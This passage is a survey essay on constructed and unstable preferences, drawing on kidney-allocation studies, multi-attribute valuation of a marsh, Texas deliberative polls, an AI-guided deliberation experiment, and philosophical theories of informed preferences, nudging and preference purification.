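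While explaining their reasoning, four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a fact mattered. One had said that a patient's ability to work after the transplant was irrelevant, but then got stuck on the difference in working hours between two patients, "even though I said that shouldn't matter", because it now seemed to be a sign of quality of life. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two others changed their minds about whether dependents should count.

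These people clearly cared about something before the interview. Most could say which facts mattered more to them. Many said they were weighing the facts against each other, but none of these people could give precise weights. Their preferences were unformulated, much like those of the Alaska respondents. The participant who changed their mind about working hours had noticed that a fact they had dismissed was connected to something they valued, and had probably not stopped valuing anything.

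This looks like moral learning, but a good explanation doesn't guarantee that someone has learned. People may invent reasons when an interviewer asks for them, and they are not always right about what influences their choices. In the larger kidney study, participants who completed all five sessions rated how much each fact had influenced them. Those with the most stable answers tended to rate more facts as important than their choices seemed to depend on.

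### Telling a change of mind from noise

Suppose that two people each judge the same pair of patients ten times. Their choices, in order, are:

- Carla: A A A A A A A B B B
- David: A B A A A B A A B A

Carla and David are both 70% stable by the formula, which ignores the order of their answers. But Carla seems to have changed her mind after the seventh session, while David seems to waver. A hospital that wanted to follow their views should probably give more weight to Carla's last three answers and treat David as leaning towards A.

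Asking participants only twice could not have revealed this difference, because two interviews cannot separate a real change of attitude from random fluctuation (Zaller and Feldman 1992). With more sessions, a researcher can check whether answers move further from the first one as time passes. Converse did this with three interviews and found no such drift in political opinions. The kidney study did find some, since session models agreed less as the gap between sessions grew. Pure noise would not produce this pattern, so some participants were probably changing how they decided. But the correlation was only −0.12, so time probably explains little of the disagreement.

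Lasting changes can still have bad causes. The 147 participants who were most stable on both measures tended to rely more and more on the fact that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have worked out what they cared about and dropped the distractions, or they may have grown tired of comparing eight facts for 60 pairs at a time and looked for a shortcut. Carla's record would look the same in either case, but an AI system should follow participants' later answers if they were learning and their earlier ones if they were tired.

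There is a similar problem with the 153 participants who were unstable on both measures. They kept using many facts and changing how much weight they gave them. The team suggests that they may not have formed their preferences yet, in which case researchers should show them more pairs and wait. Or they may have treated each case as a new and difficult decision, in which case researchers could use their current answers but point out the contradictions. Some may also have answered partly at random, which would make their weights appear to change between sessions even if their values did not.

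Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from choices alone why a person changed, and also need to collect reasons. I think they are right that choices alone cannot identify the cause, but choices can still rule out some explanations. Both kidney teams showed people some pairs twice within a session. In the larger study a session took about 22 minutes, so a reversal within it is unlikely to reflect much moral growth. If people contradicted themselves as often within a session as between sessions, most of the inconsistency would probably be noise, but the stability formula pools the two kinds of repeat. Researchers could also test for fatigue by giving people a long rest and then a short session. If their old, more complicated way of judging came back, they were probably tired before. If it didn't, learning would be more likely, though they might just have got used to the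 simpler one.

Even then, someone has to decide which changes are improvements. A participant might stop counting past crimes because she has thought about fairness, or because she has just watched a film about a sympathetic criminal. In both cases she could have a reason, and her new answers could be stable. One proposal is to ask which answer she would stand by after further reflection, but that requires a theory of good reflection.

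### What unstable answers do to predictions

Keswani and colleagues also trained AI models to predict participants' choices. Models trained on each person's own answers made about 16 more mistakes per hundred predictions for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 per hundred. The paper's summary gives these gaps as "5-16%", but they are percentage points. Predictions for the unstable group also tended to get worse as the training data got older.

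Some of these extra mistakes are unavoidable. If someone chooses patient A 85% of the time and the other patient the rest of the time, with no pattern to when she switches, the best possible prediction is always A, and it will be wrong 15% of the time. A model could therefore capture her values perfectly and still have a high error rate.

The models made the fewest mistakes about the stable participants, who were also the ones who simplified their decisions from session to session. If they did this out of fatigue, the models were accurate partly because these people had stopped paying attention to things that mattered to them.

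## Forming values with help: structured interviews and group deliberation

People who have not worked out what they want may need help thinking more than a better-worded question. Gregory and colleagues built their alternative to contingent valuation on this idea. They thought survey designers should work like architects who help respondents build a value, but had been working like archaeologists trying to uncover one without disturbing it. They argued that since questions shape the answers anyway, researchers should shape them deliberately and keep a record of how they did it.

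The method comes from decision analysis, a set of techniques for choosing between options that differ in several ways. It replaces one very hard question, such as how much you would pay to protect a marsh, with many easier ones. It also replaces a thousand or more brief interviews with long sessions for fewer than a hundred people.

### Pricing a marsh in stages

The procedure runs as follows:

1. *List what matters.* An analyst brings together between three and ten small groups with different interests, such as environmental campaigners and local businesses. They name every way in which one outcome could be better or worse than another. Each item on the list is an attribute.
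2. *Define a measure for each attribute and fix its range.* For a polluted lake, part of "scenic beauty" might become the number of dead fish per acre of beach, from none to the most that anyone expects.
3. *Score the options.* On each attribute, the worst level gets 0 and the best gets 100, and participants place the other levels in between.
4. *Weigh the swings.* Participants compare the swing from worst to best on one attribute with the swing from worst to best on another.
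5. *Add up the results, and only then convert them to money.* The analyst also varies the numbers to see which of them affect the answer.

People need help with the first step because they generally overlook relevant considerations and concentrate on whatever is most prominent (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008). The fourth step is easy to get wrong because participants have to weigh the particular changes at stake, not homes and herons in general. Although almost everyone will agree that homes matter more than herons, the herons may deserve more weight if the options differ by one flooded shed and a thousand herons. The analyst therefore can't alter the ranges of these changes halfway through.

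If x is an option, v₁(x) its score on the first attribute and w₁ the weight of that attribute, the total value of the option is:

**V(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x)**

Suppose a county could restore the whole marsh or only half of it, and a group of residents has settled on three attributes for comparing the options. They look at each attribute's swing, meaning how much it changes between the two options. They give 100 points to the swing that matters most to them and fewer points to the others. If the points total 200, the analyst divides each score by 200 to get weights that add up to 1.

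| Attribute (worst to best) | Swing points | Weight | Whole marsh | Half the marsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes at risk of flooding (50 to 0) | 100 | 0.5 | 10 homes, score 80 | 20 homes, score 60 |
| Nesting pairs of herons (0 to 40) | 60 | 0.3 | 40 pairs, score 100 | 20 pairs, score 70 |
| Farm income lost each year ($200,000 to $0) | 40 | 0.2 | $200,000, score 0 | $50,000, score 75 |

The residents gave 20 pairs of herons a score of 70 because they cared more about having some herons than about having twice as many. The totals are:

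- Whole marsh: (0.5 × 80) + (0.3 × 100) + (0.2 × 0) = 70
- Half the marsh: (0.5 × 60) + (0.3 × 70) + (0.2 × 75) = 66

The analyst converts points to money using farm income, the attribute already in dollars. Saving $200,000 of farm income adds 0.2 × 100 = 20 points, so one point is worth $10,000. The whole marsh leads by four points, or $40,000 a year. But the lead is fragile, since half the marsh would have come out ahead if the residents had given the farm swing 51 points instead of 40.

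The analyst checks the answers for consistency along the way. Someone who thinks one swing is worth twice as much as a second, and the second four times as much as a third, should agree that the first is worth eight times as much as the third. The analyst also has to check that people can value each attribute separately, because the formula adds the scores. If the residents cared about herons only where visitors could see them, for example, they couldn't score herons without knowing where the footpaths were.

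This procedure avoids some defects of willingness-to-pay surveys. Participants don't have to offer to pay for damage that a company caused, which many people refuse to do. They also can't overlook the number of birds, because they score 20 pairs and 40 pairs on the same scale. But their scores don't prove that the difference matters to them, since anyone who sees the two numbers side by side can tell which should score higher.

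The conversion to money is harder to defend. The $40,000 depends on how the residents compared farm income with floods and herons, and the pricing experiments suggest that people often have no settled rate of exchange between money and such things. Gregory and colleagues recommend converting at several points in the calculation, for instance by using house prices as well as lost income. The analyst can then see whether the conversions disagree. When an ordinary respondent says "forty dollars", the analyst can't see how she reached that figure.

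### Dams, dairy farms and energy policy

Robin Gregory later described two applications in *Economic Research and Policy Concerning Water Use and Watershed Management* (1999), the proceedings of a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) workshop. In one, about 20 representatives of different interests had to recommend how much water a hydroelectric scheme should release into the Alouette River in British Columbia. They asked whether a given loss of electricity was worth a given gain in salmon, and never calculated a total value. They stopped looking for better figures once both ends of the likely range led to the same decision.

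In the other application, 89 people around Tillamook Bay, Oregon, were asked to work through booklets about protecting the local rivers and wetlands. One plan would fence livestock out of streams and leave a strip of vegetation along the banks. Of the 28 people who considered it, 13 chose a 15-foot strip and 15 a 50-foot strip. Cutting the cost of the wider strip from $6 million to $4.5 million changed nobody's choice. But when the plan took 300 acres of farmland instead of 3,000, 14 out of 17 people favoured the wider strip. Opponents of the wider strip had apparently been worried about land and not public spending, which a single question about willingness to pay would not have revealed. With so few participants, these results are weak evidence about the rest of the county.

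People don't always agree with the formula's result. In *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*, Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel describe two forums where members of the West German public weighed long-term energy policies. The participants' totals often conflicted with their intuitive judgements. They were eager to resolve these conflicts and did so, moving towards more moderate policies. The formula may have revealed something they had missed, their intuitions may have revealed something missing from the formula, or they may have compromised between the two.

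### A building code for preferences

*Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) proposed a "building code", a set of standards for surveys and interviews that help people form preferences. The code identifies what can go wrong at each stage of forming a preference and suggests remedies. *Constructed preference stability* (Brouwer, 2012) mentions four of these faults: looking at the problem too narrowly, representing it badly, misunderstanding the information, and avoiding trade-offs. A preference is well built if the person formed it without such faults. The standards also depend on the purpose. A company that wants to predict sales should let people choose with as little care as they take in a shop, while a government designing a policy has reason to want more careful answers.

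Some of the faults are hard to remove. In *Stated Preference* (2000), the proceedings of another EPA workshop, John Payne described an experiment on five environmental programmes: preventing oil spills, clearing the air over the Grand Canyon, and protecting salmon, migratory birds and red wolves. Respondents knew from the start that they would value all five and had read about each, but they still offered much more for whichever came first. Reminding people of the alternatives was evidently not enough, and they had to put a price on one programme before they took the others into account.

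However, this kind of practice creates a new problem, because the order in which people value the programmes affects how much they offer. People who started with oil spills, the programme they valued most, went on to offer more for the air, the birds and the salmon than people who started with wolves. The total for all five therefore differed between the groups, even though everyone had valued the same programmes by the end. Oil spills still ranked first whether Payne's team asked about money or importance.

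Julie Hewitt, an EPA economist who commented on the building code at the workshop, praised its authors for their caution. They had mentioned the idea that some expressions of preference are better than others, and she was relieved that they didn't pursue it, because researchers would have had to judge which ones were better. But she was nervous about survey designers who drop a question because the answers "didn't make sense". If researchers need a survey to learn how people value something, she said, they shouldn't have firm expectations about the answers.

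Few researchers have tested the code as a whole. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* reports an attempt to apply it with two participants, both managers of oyster habitats. They trained in the method and practised on a familiar decision before turning to the real one. Afterwards they no longer seemed to put too much weight on the most important attribute.

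### What a weekend of discussion changed in Texas

The methods so far help individuals or small groups break a decision into parts. Another approach is to have a large and varied group debate it. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, organisers survey a random sample of the public and then invite them to spend a weekend talking to each other and to experts. At the end, participants answer the same questions again. Luskin, Fishkin and Plane (1999) describe the aim as seeing what public opinion would be if people knew more about the issues and had thought harder about them.

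Between 1996 and 1998, eight Texas electricity companies used this method to ask their customers how to meet the state's future demand. The Center for Deliberative Democracy's *Energy Choices* (2010) reports that the share willing to pay more each month for wind and solar power rose from 52% to 84%, averaged across the eight polls. In Houston, support for using more renewable energy rose from 51% to 76%, and support for more energy-saving programmes rose from 48% to 64%, according to UT Austin's *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources* (1998).

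These large changes may not be changes in what people valued. An account on Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, explains the 84% by what participants learned about costs. Many of them were not offering to pay very much, and had probably discovered that a couple of dollars a month would buy a good deal of wind power. Someone who had always wanted clean energy but thought it would cost her $50 a month could say no on Friday and yes on Sunday without changing her values.

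The result also depends on the question asked. The National Civic League's *Deliberative Polling and the Rise of Wind Power in Texas* reports that when customers had to say which option their company should pursue first, support for renewables fell in many of the polls, sometimes dramatically, while support for energy efficiency rose in all of them. Participants became more willing to pay for wind and solar power but, in many places, less inclined to put it first. These findings are consistent, but supporters of renewables and supporters of efficiency could each cite the polls in their favour.

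The before-and-after figures also don't show which part of the weekend mattered. It could have been the briefing, the experts, the other participants, or just having two days to think. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) found that members of citizens' juries changed their views more while gathering information and reflecting on it than during the formal discussion.

### Time to think about the North Sea

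Deliberative monetary valuation applies the same idea to prices. People learn about a public good and discuss or reflect on it before they say what it is worth, as the Tillamook groups did. There is little evidence on how much discussion alone contributes. The fifteen people who valued states of health in an earlier study changed few of their answers after talking, but they were valuing illnesses in terms of risk rather than public goods in terms of money.

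The effect of having time to think is easier to study. Brouwer posted a questionnaire about marine reserves in the Dutch North Sea to 7,000 households, so that people could answer at their own pace. About 17% replied. They read about the state of the sea, considered three policies, and then said whether they would pay a given amount of extra tax each year for ten years. Most were also asked about a second amount. Almost a third said the questionnaire had not influenced the value they placed on protecting the sea, while 41% said it had to some degree and 5% said it had a lot. People who knew less about the subject beforehand reported more influence.

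Based on the first vote alone, people who reported some influence would pay €92.50 on average and the others €65.30, though the difference could be due to chance. When Brouwer used both votes, the figures were €97.90 and €92.30. He concluded that practice in choosing filters out the effect of the questionnaire. But the gap narrowed mainly because the estimate for the supposedly uninfluenced group rose by €27, which the follow-up price may have caused. The opening price certainly mattered, since it strongly predicted the maximum people later named.

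Two weeks later, Brouwer telephoned people who had given their numbers and repeated the questions:

| | First answer | Two weeks later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about one price | €186.50 | €162.90 | −12.7% |
| Asked about two prices, first vote only | €142.00 | €137.40 | −3.2% |
| Asked about two prices, both votes | €109.20 | €107.50 | −1.6% |

None of these changes was statistically significant. If time to think had any effect, it seems to have lowered people's answers slightly. Brouwer also thinks the table shows that asking people about two prices makes their preferences more stable, but the single-price group had only 89 members and a large margin of error, so the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

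### An AI partner before the discussion

In October 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind and MIT published a test of whether people deliberate better if they have reflected first. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, recruited Americans to discuss one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people on Medicaid to work, or letting the police use live facial recognition in public. Everyone read a short neutral briefing. They then spent seven minutes in one of three ways:

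- talking to an AI model whose instructions were to stay neutral, to ask what they knew and what they were only assuming, and to have them consider how an opponent might reason;
- answering much the same questions alone in writing;
- watching an unrelated video.

After that, they discussed the policy by text message in groups of three. The final sample had 1,173 people in 391 groups.

The groups that had talked to the AI had better discussions, with more fully argued messages. The effect was modest, at 0.31 standard deviations compared with the video and 0.27 compared with the written exercise. The first figure puts about 62% of the AI groups above the median video group. The benefit was concentrated in groups whose members initially disagreed. The written exercise did not detectably improve discussion, and it left people less sure that they understood the policy. These results call for some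 caution because the AI model that talked to participants also graded their discussions, though the researchers checked its grades against those of another model and human readers.

For our question, the changes of opinion matter more than the quality of the messages. During the seven minutes, 30% of the AI group changed their rating of the policy on a seven-point support scale, compared with 23% of the writing group and 17% of the video group. But the video group then moved more during the discussion, and by the end the average change was nearly the same in all three groups: 0.73 points after the AI, 0.76 after writing and 0.79 after the video. The direction of change did not differ either.

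Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI did not systematically steer anyone. It does suggest that the AI itself did not change where people ended up on average. But all three conditions had the same briefing and ended in the same kind of discussion, so the comparison can't show whether the briefing or the discussion steered everyone the same way.

### The facilitator's influence

All of these methods are open to the objection that whoever runs the session can change what the participants end up wanting by choosing which issues to list, which facts to present or who will be in the room. The participants' final answers can't show that these choices were good. If preferences are evidence of welfare, then a procedure that forms a preference creates the evidence it is supposed to collect.

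Gregory and colleagues accept that "every value elicitation method affects the values being elicited," and theirs surely will too. It gives the analyst plenty of opportunities to influence the result. Suppose the analyst for the marsh replaces "herons" with three attributes: herons, ducks and rare plants. If a resident spreads her points evenly over the list, the change raises wildlife's share of the weight from one-third to three-fifths. The order of questions offers another opportunity. As Hewitt remarked, Payne's experiment shows the EPA how to get a lower figure for a programme, by asking about other programmes first, and by implication how to get a higher one.

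Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, go further and argue that the will of a group does not exist independently of the procedures for finding it. They point out that deliberative polls let people reflect, but only on options the organisers have chosen. They think the results should guide public debate rather than settle decisions. Revel also helped to run the experiment with the AI partner.

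How damaging the objection is depends on whether participants already had preferences when they arrived. If someone's preference was unformed, the facilitator has little to get right or wrong, and a different facilitator might have produced a different preference with equal justification. If the preference existed but was unformulated, the facilitator can get it wrong. The man who visits his mother every Sunday may not know how much salary the visits are worth to him, but he would probably notice if a list of what matters to him left her out. That gives him some protection against a careless analyst, but less against one who lists everything and then suggests the weights.

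One reply to the objection is that a fair procedure doesn't need anything else to certify it. The Houston participants heard from competing experts, state regulators and the electricity company. Gregory and colleagues have the affected groups list the attributes themselves, and write down each step so that critics can examine it. We accept a jury's verdict on similar grounds, even though another jury might have disagreed.

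This is a good reason to treat the outcome as a legitimate public decision, but a weaker reason to think it is good for the participants, because even a fair discussion can rest on a false belief that everyone shares. Courts that award damages would also have to choose between two fair procedures that produce different sums.

A second reply is to look for agreement between groups. If separate groups with different facilitators reach the same conclusion, no single facilitator can be responsible for it. The eight Texas polls offer some evidence of this kind, since customers moved towards energy efficiency in all of them. But the polls used the same format within a few years of each other, so although they show that the procedure gives repeatable results, they don't show that a different procedure would lead to the same conclusion.

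The agreement also has to be independent. When groups of residents arrive at different totals, Gregory and colleagues suggest that the analyst go back to each group and ask whether it could accept small changes that would bring the totals closer. This may be sensible mediation, but any resulting agreement is no longer evidence that the groups valued the marsh equally.

Groups that never meet might still agree for a bad reason, such as group polarisation, the tendency of people who already lean the same way to lean further after talking to each other. If several groups start with the same slight majority, they could all exaggerate it. The rise from 52% to 84% in Texas would fit this pattern, but other results don't. In Houston, support for more energy-saving programmes went from a minority to a majority over the weekend. In Vermont, support for generating most or all of the state's electricity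 at home fell from 78% to 69%. The West German participants moved towards moderate policies. Random samples and competing experts probably help prevent polarisation, because they make it harder for people to hear only their own side.

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, only the people who wrote alone became more extreme in their views. They ended the exercise slightly further from the middle of the scale than people who had watched the video. Group discussion then brought people closer together in every condition, most of all after the AI conversation. But opinions can converge and polarise at the same time. If three people start at 5, 6 and 7 on a seven-point scale and all finish at 7, they now agree, but their average has moved to the extreme. The 88 groups that had no opponents to begin with would be the best place to look for this. Their discussions were of lower quality than those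 of the mixed groups, and talking to the AI beforehand did not help.

The third reply is that a preference someone still holds long after the facilitated session has become the person's own. Brouwer's respondents gave similar answers two weeks later, which suggests their values did not vanish as soon as they posted the questionnaire. But two weeks is a short time. When he called back, only about one in ten said they had forgotten how they had voted on the first price, so many may have been repeating an answer from memory. Persistence rules out a passing mood, but an answer shaped by an arbitrary opening price or a one-sided briefing could also last.

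A county that wanted a harder test could combine the second and third replies. A bird society could run the marsh exercise with one group of residents and a developer could run it with another, each choosing its own issues and facts. A few months later, the county could give each group the other's materials and ask everyone to revise their weights. The county would have much better reason to trust the result if the two groups' weights converged. If they stayed apart, the difference between the groups' totals would be a fair measure of how much the result depended on who ran the session.

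## Informed preferences: what a person would want with full information

People in a real discussion can't learn everything or be free of influence from whoever runs it. Many philosophers and some economists therefore appeal to informed preferences instead of stated ones, meaning what people would want if they had all the relevant information and made no errors of reasoning. Nobody can observe informed preferences directly, but if people have them, they provide a standard that doesn't depend on a facilitator, and we can ask how close the results of a survey or discussion come to it.

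The economist John Harsanyi called informed preferences "true preferences", meaning those a person would have if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. He thought social policy should serve true preferences, except antisocial ones such as those based on malice or envy. His essay on the subject appears in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982).

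In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt assessed desires one at a time, calling a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly thinks about the relevant facts. For example, a man who grew up poor may crave money long after he has plenty. Whatever its origin, the craving is irrational only if it would fade once he had fully taken in how secure he is.

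In *Well-Being* (1986), James Griffin holds that the desires that count are those people form by appreciating what the desired thing is like. He gives the features of the thing a larger role than Brandt does. Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011) points out that Griffin thinks only good things are reasonable to desire. If Griffin is right, we need some idea of what is good before we can say which desires count.

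### A traveller who wants milk

Peter Railton proposed the most influential version. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he describes a traveller called Lonnie, who is far from home, feels miserable and longs for a tall glass of milk. Railton works out what is good for Lonnie as follows:

1. Start with Lonnie as he is, craving included.
2. Imagine Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete, vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings.
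3. Ask what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were back in Lonnie's position.
4. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, although Lonnie can't tell, and that milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. He also knows how little Lonnie would enjoy clear fluids and how quickly they would help. He would want Lonnie to want the fluids.
5. So clear fluids are good for Lonnie, and milk is not.

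The third step is to ask for advice because the two men have different needs. A post on the forum LessWrong, co-written by crazy88, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. She should look up when it starts, but her fully informed self has no desire to look it up because she already knows the time.

Railton adds that the fluids are good because of facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and situation, not because Lonnie-Plus recommends them. The recommendation reflects those facts.

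The theory handles this case well because Lonnie already wants to feel better and is only wrong about what would help. The Texan who rejects wind power because she thinks it would cost her $50 a month is in the same position. Information can also produce a new preference. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) mentions someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it. Similarly, the traveller at the cheese counter has no ranking of the two cheeses but could probably form one after tasting both, because his palate would respond to them.

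### When the facts run out

Information helps much less when a person has to weigh one thing against another. The casino gamblers knew the exact odds and prizes, and many still chose one bet and put a higher price on the other. Learning more about the bets could not have settled how much prize money to give up for better odds. The people who judged kidney patients also had every relevant fact, since the researchers had invented the patients, yet they changed their answers from one session to the next.

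Requiring people to reason without errors doesn't settle what they want. A gambler who chooses one bet but puts a higher price on the other can become consistent by changing either his choice or his prices.

Suppose we gave the man who visits his mother every Sunday a perfect forecast of his life with the better job and without it. He might see at once what he wanted, in which case he already had a preference and needed only the facts to recognize it. Or he might still be unable to choose.

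Railton allows that several sets of wants may appeal equally to the informed self, in which case several options are equally good for the actual person. This is reasonable for a theory of welfare, but being unable to choose isn't always a tie. Someone who can't choose between two jobs may still be unable to choose after one salary goes up by a hundred dollars, which would have broken a tie. And a county that needs to know what the marsh is worth gets little help from learning that several answers are equally good.

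An informed self might also form a preference that the information allows but does not require. Shemmer imagines his informed self undergoing a religious conversion of this kind and wanting the actual Shemmer to convert too. He thinks it would be unreasonable for his actual self to follow. He proposes that the informed self should want for the actual person only what that person could have reason to accept, but concludes that the resulting account no longer matches our ordinary idea of well-being.

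The theory also needs a standard by which the informed self decides what to recommend. Suppose he has become a wine expert and knows that expensive wine would be wasted on his actual self. He should adjust his advice accordingly. Shemmer argues that if the standard is whatever would benefit the actual person, the theory has used the idea of well-being to explain well-being.

### Knowing every life from the inside

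Railton's adviser needs vivid knowledge of every life the actual person could lead. In 1994 David Sobel argued that nobody could have this knowledge. We can judge some lives only by living them, and living one may make us unable to experience another as it would have been. In Sobel's example, an adviser who has experienced many possible first kisses can no longer experience one as somebody who has never kissed anyone.

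Sobel considered an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. But if the adviser's point of view is very different by then, remembering a life may not be much like living it. The process might also drive the adviser insane, or make ordinary life seem so limited by comparison that he would think his actual self better off dead.

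Connie Rosati (1995) raised a related problem, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her paper. A person who tries liquorice ice cream and then peach has the same tastes throughout. But someone choosing between a life of caring about other people's feelings and one of refusing to notice them is also choosing what sort of person will judge the result. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so adaptable that he had no character of his own on which to base a preference.

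Norlin replies that this objection counts only against theories that require *full* information. A theory could instead be based on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. That weaker requirement is sensible, but it creates a problem when the decision depends on what she can't know. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't know what having a child will be like for them until they have one. According to *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, she concludes that they can't rationally decide by comparing what life would be like with and without a child.

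Another reply is to use several advisers. Crazy88's post suggests simulating many versions of a person who have developed along different paths, and letting them vote and trade as a parliament, so that no single mind has to contain every life. But each member still knows only some of the lives, and somebody has to choose the members and the voting rules. The post offers the parliament as a way for an AI system to estimate what a person values. Some error is acceptable in such an estimate, but not in a definition of the person's good.

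A commenter on *Against utilitarianism*, gwern's reconstruction of Sobel's argument, suggests it may be best to accept that some lives have no ranking when a person's informed selves recommend different ones. He compares well-being to baldness, since we don't expect a definition of baldness to settle every borderline case. This saves the theory from Sobel's and Rosati's objections, because we can still say that reading a good book is better than a beating. But it leaves the theory without an answer in the cases where people's actual preferences are most unsettled.

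### The order in which the facts arrive

An adviser who could absorb everything might still reach different conclusions depending on what he learned first. Railton recognises this problem. We can often say how one new fact would change someone's desires, and he hopes to build up to full information through a series of such small changes. But he admits that whether the order matters is "a big 'if'". He also observes that people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, which suggests that all of a person's beliefs together might determine most of what that person wants.

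Some of the earlier experiments count against this hope. Question order affected both the prices students put on unpleasant sounds and the total Payne's respondents offered for five environmental programmes, even though everyone in each experiment had considered the same things by the end.

Railton could reply that people swayed by an arbitrary opening price are far from ideal, and that a perfectly rational adviser would ignore it. This seems right about prices, but experiences can shape people's judgments without any mistake on their part. A student who spends a year in a monastery and then a year on a trading floor may judge the trading by what she learned in the monastery. If she had started on the trading floor, she might have judged the monastery as a trader would. It is hard to see what would make either order correct.

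Sometimes what a person prefers depends on what she chooses. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes a person who knows that she will prefer to be single if she marries and to be married if she stays single. She already has the relevant facts, but she can't determine from them which of these preferences to satisfy.

### Why the informed self should have authority

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked why an informed self's answer should carry any weight if the person's actual desires don't, even if such a self could exist and would give a single answer. He compared desires to a watch. We have a reason to replace a weak battery because there is a correct time that the watch might fail to show. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and the battery wouldn't matter.

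If things are good for us because we want them, we seem to have no reason to improve our wants before consulting them. The only reason to improve them is apparently that some things are good for us whether or not we want them, and informed desires are a better guide to those things. Enoch concluded that defenders of informed preferences must either give up the idea that desires make things good or admit that they added the information requirement only to avoid embarrassing results. He made an exception for those who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value.

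Sobel answers that a desire based on a false picture is not a desire for the thing as it is. Information gives the person an accurate forecast of what each option would be like, which is a fact about the option and not about what is good. He compares this to testing which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavours and vary the order so that she can taste each one properly, but they don't need to know which flavour ought to win. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

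Sobel's reply explains why we should give people facts. It works especially well for ice cream because once the taster knows what each flavour is like, her own liking determines which one she prefers. It doesn't explain how to proceed when someone has an accurate forecast and is still torn. The theory needs further justification if it then requires her to make her desires coherent, or ranks one way of doing so above another.

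Rosati doubted that people would care what their informed selves wanted. My informed self may understand everyone's feelings and want me to be more tactful, but if I have little empathy, his wishes may not move me. Norlin compares this to a person who hates chocolate, who needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her wants her to. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that we should count people's ideals among their motives. If I already wish I were kinder, my informed self's view is less foreign to me.

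Sobel points out that we ask local people which restaurants are good without feeling that their advice threatens our identity. But we ask people whose tastes we expect to share. We have a clear reason to follow advice about what we would enjoy with our present tastes, but a weaker one if acquiring the information behind the advice would have changed those tastes.

### Cake or fruit at the front of the counter

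Behavioural economists use a version of the same idea to design policies. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) imagine a cafeteria director whose customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. She could arrange the food in the way she thinks would make the customers best off, or try to give them what they would choose on their own.

Sunstein and Thaler argue that the second policy makes no sense. If the arrangement has a large effect on what customers take, "their true 'preferences' do not formally exist". Something has to go at the front, so the director can't avoid influencing people, and she might as well influence them for their own good. She should still leave every item on sale, which is why Sunstein and Thaler call their approach *libertarian* paternalism.

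In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein say they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. This standard is close to Harsanyi's definition, and it fits awkwardly with the cafeteria example. If customers had no preference between cake and fruit until they saw the counter, it is unclear what judgement the director should respect.

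In what the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification, an economist treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what the person would have preferred without those mistakes. Sometimes this is easy. When energy companies sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, many customers fail to pick the cheapest. We can safely assume they would rather pay less.

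Coffee mugs are a harder case for informed preferences. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave some students a mug and asked how much money they would take for it. They asked other students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups faced the same outcomes, a mug or cash, but the median value was $7.12 for the students who had a mug and $3.12 for the others. At least one of these figures seems mistaken, but the experiment doesn't show which.

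### Is there a rational person inside?

The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that purification assumes each of us has an inner rational agent. This agent's preferences are perfectly consistent, but our faulty psychology distorts them when we express them. The economists see no evidence that such an agent exists.

Imagine an ordinary customer called Joe, who takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. Now imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings together with Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory that holds every published fact. If Sunstein and Thaler are right, SuperReasoner's choice tells us what Joe really prefers. The three economists argue that it may not:

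1. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit would be.
2. If these facts showed that the fruit was better for him overall, he would choose it wherever it was.
3. But there may be no correct way to weigh enjoyment against health, in which case his reasoning leaves the question open.
4. Since he has Joe's feelings, he is still drawn to whatever is at the front.
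5. He breaks no rule of reasoning if he gives in to that feeling, so his choice can depend on the display just as Joe's does.

If a truly rational person had to have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and that ranking would not be a fact about Joe.

A problem that the French economist Maurice Allais devised shows the difficulty with numbers. Many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Expected utility theory, which multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds the results, does not allow both. Let the utility of nothing be 0, the utility of $500,000 be 1, and the utility of $2,500,000 be m:

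- The first preference requires 1 > 0.10m + 0.89, so m must be less than 1.1.
- The second requires 0.10m > 0.11, so m must be more than 1.1.

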